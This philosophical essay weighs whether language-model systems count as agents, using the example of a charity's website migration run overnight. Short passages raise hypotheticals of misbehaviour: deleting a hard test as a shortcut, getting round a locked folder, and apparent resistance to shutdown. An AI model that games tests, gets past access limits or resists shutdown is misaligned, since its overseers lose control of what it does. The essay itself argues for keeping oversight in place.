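Perrier and Bennett set four conditions for agency. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing during one run, remain the same from one run to another, and not be full of contradictions in its description or conduct. They argue that systems built on language models struggle with all four because the model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, its output depends partly on chance, small changes in wording can alter what it does, and everything reaches it as text. They conclude that such systems have trouble meeting any criteria for agency.

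The appeal to chance is the least convincing part of this argument. If the manager had started the job twice, the two runs might have chosen different databases. That might show that the runs were not the same agent, but it doesn't show that neither was an agent. A teacher who marks the same essays twice will also grade some of them differently, though the teacher is clearly an agent.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. Suppose the notes say to keep the old booking numbers, but a summary written overnight adds "if possible". The system might then renumber every booking, although it had learned nothing that counted against its earlier decision. Perrier and Bennett say that shortening or altering the history can reverse decisions like this, and that any apparent persistence depends on how a user edits the text rather than on the model. In the charity's case, however, no user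 is editing the text, because the manager is asleep. The model writes the summaries and the software stores them, so any continuity belongs to the system as a whole. The amount will vary between systems, and Perrier and Bennett sensibly recommend measuring it before, during and after deployment.

They also observe that a human agent's identity depends on a body and a unified mind, while a corporation's depends on stable institutions such as the law. The assembled system is more like the corporation. If the developer replaced the model with a newer version, the system could continue the same task with the same notes, as a firm keeps operating when its director retires.

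Copying is harder to deal with. If the software duplicated everything at midnight and the two copies finished the site in different ways, neither would have a better claim to have made the evening's decisions. This is a puzzle about how to count agents, but it hardly shows that nothing was acting before midnight.

The assembled system, over the course of one job, seems to be the best of the four candidates because it is the smallest thing that both adopted the plan and corrected the mistakes.

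### What the night's work is evidence of

That nobody was supervising shows only that the system has a good deal of operational autonomy, as a nightly backup does.

Barandiaran and Almendros point out that errors can accumulate when no human is there to catch them. In their example, someone following a recipe with 98 per cent accuracy could still put a mixture of flour, salt and eggshells in the fridge. Suppose building the website takes 200 steps, and the system gets each one right 98 per cent of the time and never goes back to fix anything. Its chance of getting all 200 right is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 per cent. A system that regularly finishes jobs of this length must therefore be either extremely accurate or good at noticing and repairing its mistakes, and to repair them it must keep track of what it was trying to do.

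Evaluators sometimes express this ability as a time horizon, which is the task length at which a system succeeds on half of the tasks. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, not how long the system runs. A horizon of eight hours would be good evidence of planning ability on tasks like those in the test, though the system would still fail half of the eight-hour ones. It would be weaker evidence about work with unclear aims and no automatic test to reveal mistakes. We also couldn't infer from it whether the system's ability to plan resulted from its agency or the reverse.

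Completing a long task also doesn't show that the system is committed to its plan as well as able to compute one. We could test for commitment by rewording the notes without changing their meaning and seeing whether the system changes course. We could also offer it a shortcut that the plan rules out, such as deleting a difficult test. If it kept to the plan in both cases but revised it on learning that the database was faulty, the plan would play much of the role that Nadia's intention to lecture in Bristol played for her.

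Evidence of endorsement is much weaker. In the morning, the manager might read in the log that Robin was tempted to skip the tests and is glad to have resisted. The model learned from human writing, where such remarks are common, so it might well produce this one whether or not anything in the system favoured one motive over another. Keshet (2026) makes a similar point about moral language in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking one in another conversation, with no way to reconcile the two.

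Planting an internal state whose content is known gives researchers better evidence than relying on what a model happens to say. For example, they can strengthen the pattern of activity that normally accompanies the idea of a bridge, then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. If it names the idea before writing anything else that could have given it away, and rarely claims to notice something when researchers have planted nothing, its report depends on its internal state and not only on familiar phrases. But a model could notice a state without endorsing or rejecting it, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict could describe his craving accurately and still not care whether it moved him to act.

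We would have evidence of a second-order volition if the system's preference about its motives affected what it does. For example, it might add a rule to its own software that blocks any change it hasn't tested, and the rule might later stop it from making one. This would be stronger evidence than the remark in the log, but still inconclusive, because careful programmers often write such rules and the system may only be doing the same.

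### An argument about responsibility

Some arguments against AI agency are really about something narrower. Keshet argues as follows:

1. Only an agent that can take on commitments can be morally responsible for what it does.
2. An agent can take on commitments only if it has intrinsic intentionality and is capable of self-attributed action.
3. Being an agent of this kind is what free will amounts to where responsibility is concerned.
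4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and aren't capable of self-attributed action, so they don't have free will of that kind.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the one who has it, not just for an observer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly reads 22 degrees is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for people. Self-attributed action is action that an agent takes to be its own and can answer for. Keshet therefore uses "commitment" to mean more than a plan that resists reconsideration.

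Keshet's title refers to how a model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, roughly a word or part of a word, and the software selects one. The software may always take the most likely token or select partly at random. Keshet is right that randomness doesn't turn this selection into choosing, just as an 80 per cent chance of suppressing its desire didn't give O'Brien's computer control over that desire.

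However, this refutes only the view that the sampling is the choice. When the system decides between two databases, it writes several pages comparing them, and the comparison changes which one it is likely to name at the end. Keshet replies that such intermediate steps are still statistical selection, and that the model doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. That may be so, but describing single tokens can't establish it, just as describing single nerve cells can't establish that nobody deliberates.

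Keshet's case against intrinsic intentionality relies partly on the claim that models trained on text work in a closed world of symbols. The charity's system is less closed. When it writes that the payment test will pass, the software runs the test, and if the test fails, the system changes its code. Keshet could answer that the result comes back as more text and still means nothing to the model. The real disagreement seems to be the old one about whether a state can mean something to a system because of what the state does in that system.

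Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that language models lack responsibility and free will, not that they lack agency. Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A cat stalking a pigeon fits neither case, because it acts but cannot answer for what it does. Keshet writes in the abstract that no objection is enough to establish "genuine agency" in language models, but the premises support this only if genuine agency requires bearing commitments.

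### Self-maintenance and goals of one's own

Barandiaran and Almendros address agency itself. They test ChatGPT against the three conditions from *Defining Agency*, which a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets.

- Individuality: other people build and maintain the model, and what it does has no effect on it.
- Normativity: it isn't at risk of falling apart if it does badly, and its standards come from an error measure that its developers chose.
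- Interactional asymmetry: it starts only when someone prompts it. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it has some influence over its own course, and more when it has memory and tools.

They add that a model can often identify an error in its earlier output if asked, but never notices one without a prompt. In the charity's case, the software prompts the model to check its work after every change, so the assembled system catches errors that the model alone would leave. This brings the system closer to meeting the third condition, but not the first two.

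Barandiaran and Almendros title one section "LLMs are not (autonomous) agents". They need the bracketed qualifier because they concede that language models comfortably count as agents if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. They reject this view of mind because an output isn't automatically an action. That is true, but someone could accept it and explain the difference between outputs and actions by the standard theory of action or by guidance instead of by self-maintenance.

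To test how much self-maintenance matters, suppose the charity's system had to pay for its own computing and would shut down for good if its customers stopped paying. Its existence would then depend on its success, but it would still read the same files, write the same code and fix the same mistakes. If that work wasn't action before, it would be odd for a billing arrangement to make it action. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that paying for computing isn't enough self-maintenance, since a bacterium produces its own parts. But they also allow for individuality at the level of habits, and a person's habits don't produce her body.

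Other writers doubt that AI systems are agents because of where their goals come from. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium that the AI consortium IVADO held in May 2026. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued there that agency in the philosophers' sense requires pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign them. Marion Korosec-Serfaty drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, whose purposes come from within, and artefacts, whose purposes come from their makers. She thought that neither good performance nor inspecting a system's internal properties was enough to establish genuine agency.

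If having one's own ends means having chosen one's most basic goals, cats have none, and perhaps people don't either. Jeff Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, because biology and upbringing shape people too. If having one's own ends means endorsing one's goals, it is a requirement for personal autonomy. Hanna, the sect's recruiter, got her aim from the elders, but she was still recruiting.

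Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have a more precise proposal. They take human beings and higher animals as their models, and avoid making life or consciousness a condition. An agent's actions and goals always depend on three things, which its actions and goals change in turn:

- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend
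- its external environment.

An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, because their responses depend on what kind of organism they are rather than on individual experience. This requirement is stricter than Burge's, which a paramecium could meet.

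They say agents have a kind of autonomy, though not self-government. An agent's conduct is authentic in the sense that it comes from the agent's own experience. They also quote a stronger definition of authenticity, which requires that outside manipulation did not produce the action. That definition would exclude Hanna, so their argument works better without it.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found no existing system that met all the conditions for agency in the real world. The inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town, came closest. Each had a memory of past events, which it reviewed, and made plans for the day. One character, Isabella Rodriguez, was instructed to organise a Valentine's party, and the characters who accepted an invitation changed their plans to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought there was a case for counting the inhabitants as agents within the simulation, but a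 simulated town has limited possibilities. Coscientist could run chemical reactions in a real laboratory, using a language model to control a web search, a document reader, a program for running code and the laboratory equipment. But it had a fixed repertoire and returned to its initial state after each experiment. They proposed combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's tools and letting the resulting system write new tools for itself. They expected that such systems might already exist by the time their article appeared.

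The charity's system is close to this combination. It keeps notes, acts on real files, and can write a small program that it uses as a tool hours later. Whether it forms new goals is harder to judge. If it finds a security hole in the old site and adds the repair to its plan, the repair may only be a means to a good website. If its notes carry over to other customers and it starts looking for the same hole in every site, it is more like the monkey. If the company deletes the notes each morning, it is more like Coscientist. So on this model, whether something is an agent could depend on a setting for how long to keep files. This makes some sense, because without the notes the system has no individual history to draw on.

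### Whether the system believes or wants anything

In the symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi denied more directly that language models are agents. She argued that agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions, that the models have none of these, and that they behave like agents only because they reproduce patterns in what people have written. If she is right about beliefs and desires, then on the standard theory nothing acted during the night, even if the website works well.

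She is right that behaviour can mislead, since a recording of somebody asking for water isn't thirsty. But a recording doesn't adapt, and the charity's system does. When it detects that the new database rejects accented names, it stops sending them, searches for the setting responsible, and returns to its original task once the names are safe. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, would say that something in the system plays the role of a belief about the database and something else plays the role of a desire for a working site. Calling the system statistical doesn't answer this, because it describes how the system produces its behaviour and leaves open what roles its states play.

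At the same symposium, Dominic Martin proposed a lower threshold, which requires only that a system represent some of the world, have goals or preferences, and be able to act in light of both. *Active Inference* describes programs that would meet it. Their designers specify a set of preferred observations, which serve as desires, and the program keeps a running estimate of the state of the world, which serves as belief. It then selects actions that it predicts will lead to the preferred observations. Nobody has labelled a language model's states as beliefs or desires, so it is harder to establish that it has any. But nobody has labelled them in cats either, so the lack of labels doesn't show that they are missing.

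For the assembled system, the case for desires is weaker than the case for beliefs. Something in the system represents the database, and the system uses this information in many different steps. But its aim seems to depend largely on the request at the top of the text, and a different request would redirect it completely. An employee also takes on whatever job her manager gives her, but she wants to be paid and go home too, whereas the system may have only the borrowed aim. A being with one borrowed aim could perhaps still be a simple agent if it adapts what it does to pursue that aim.

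### Learning from consequences

Butlin's argument that some artificial systems are agents starts from Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at pellets of different colours and finds that the red ones are good to eat. The state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets then comes to cause pecking. Dretske counts pecking at a red pellet as an action because the bird has learned to peck in response to this internal state, and has learned to do so because the state correlates with red pellets.

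Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, would then count as an agent. It learned to output "panda" when in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to do so because of that correlation. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has one too.

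According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks learning from consequences. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the program gets the right answer after each attempt and its own answer doesn't affect which input it gets next. In reinforcement learning, the program gets a numerical reward, and its next situation depends partly on what it just did. It has to learn which actions lead to later rewards.

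One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

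Suppose a program playing a game can take a coin, which is worth 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which is worth nothing but opens a door to a prize of 10 points. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of the error each time it updates an estimate. The first time it opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. Its estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the program will come to pick up the key because of what the key leads to.

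Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and proposes that systems capable of it, which also meet Dretske's conditions, are agents in a minimal sense. The account does not require self-government or endorsement. It also does fairly well on the circularity test, because engineers call the program's outputs "actions" but the mathematics does not depend on that label.

Clémence Bergerot was more cautious at the symposium. She found rudimentary forms of identity, influence and goal-directedness in reinforcement learning, but noted that designers specify the goals and decide where the system ends. She preferred to speak of degrees of agency-like capacities. The designers' choice of reward doesn't seem to count against Butlin's view, since the bird didn't choose to find red pellets good to eat either.

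Butlin was writing about programs that play games, so applying the account to the charity's system takes a further step. Keshet describes how a model learns to predict text: it predicts each word from the real preceding words, not from its own output, and then learns which word came next. This is much closer to AlexNet than to the player with the key, so a model with only this training wouldn't be an agent on Butlin's account. But developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning the basis of agency in artificial systems, and gives the example of a model working through a puzzle in steps.

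Whether a model has a good claim to agency depends partly on the details of this later training. If developers reward it only for single answers that people like, it can learn little about consequences in the world. If they have it practise whole programming tasks and reward it when the finished program works, it can learn to run the tests before changing anything, which earns no immediate reward but helps it get the program working later. A system trained this way has a good claim to minimal agency on Butlin's account because of how it learned, regardless of how well it talks.

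Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that some systems can do something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons. These systems use a model of their environment to search ahead, working out where different actions would lead before selecting one. The charity's system appears to do this when it writes out the consequences of choosing each database. It is unsettled whether it is searching through a model of the world or imitating people who search. One could test this by altering the consequences it has written down and checking whether its choice changes.

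### What depends on the verdict

When the manager wakes up, they might want to know whether the system was safe to leave alone, who is to blame if bookings have disappeared, and whether it was all right to switch the system off. Calling the system an agent doesn't answer any of these questions, because each depends on a different property.

The main questions for oversight are what the system can access, how much it does before anyone checks, and whether anyone can stop it and restore the old site. A simple script could delete the bookings without being an agent in any sense. Instrumental behaviour also matters, because a script stops at a locked folder, whereas a system that has learned to get round obstacles may look for another way in. Some participants at the symposium took apparent resistance to shutdown as a sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify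 attributing desires, but the people in charge of the folder can make it more secure without settling that disagreement.

*Active Inference* argues that as systems get better at seeking information on their own, adjusting their preferences will work better than restricting them from outside. That is a reason to study a system's aims, but a poor reason to remove the restrictions, because nobody can yet be sure that the preferences have been adjusted correctly. Having a person nominally in charge is not enough either. Participants in the IVADO discussion worried that people gradually defer to a system that is usually right.

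The choice of candidate also has practical effects here. Stopping the night's run leaves the trained model working for everybody else, and retraining the model changes how it behaves in thousands of other jobs. A fault in the notes could remain after both.

Responsibility requires more than minimal agency, which is why we blame the owner when a dog bites the postman. Sripada asks whether an agent with a reinforcement-learning architecture could be responsible, in the sense that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. The question makes sense only if being such an agent doesn't already settle whether it is responsible. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions, which is consistent with Butlin's case for minimal agency.

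In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of AI agents suits companies that may later want to avoid blame. They hold that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, not a property of an individual. Part of their evidence is that the grammar of some languages, such as Samoan, can mark who a speaker treats as the one doing something. Such evidence shows how people attribute agency, but not that these attributions can't be right or wrong. Making agency depend on attribution also invites the regress that Dennett has to avoid. Their suspicion doesn't depend on this theory, though. Even if the charity's system is an agent, the company that sold it and the manager who left it to handle the bookings unsupervised could still share the blame.

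Mistaking an agent for a non-agent can also do harm. Alexis Morin-Martel told the symposium that as people find it harder to distinguish machines from human beings, they may start to doubt that whoever they are dealing with is an agent. For example, someone who emails the charity to complain about a lost booking may dismiss a fluent apology as automated, even though the manager wrote it herself.

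Moral consideration probably depends on something other than agency. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably sufficient for moral patienthood (mattering morally for one's own sake) and may be necessary for it. A system could pursue goals without feeling anything, and something could, at least in principle, suffer without being able to act. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that if an artificial system's actions were as authentic as ours, it might no longer be fitting to treat it as a mere instrument. Sebo distinguishes minimal agency, agency with beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which includes the ability to revise one's desires for reasons, and connects the last two more closely with moral status. On these views, evidence about endorsement would matter a good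 deal, but it is currently the weakest part of the evidence about agency in AI systems.

If sentience determines whether the manager may switch the system off, she can't settle the question by judging the quality of the website. She would also need to know which candidate was sentient. Stopping the night's run would end the running instance but leave the trained model unchanged, and the assembled system could start again the next evening if the notes survived.
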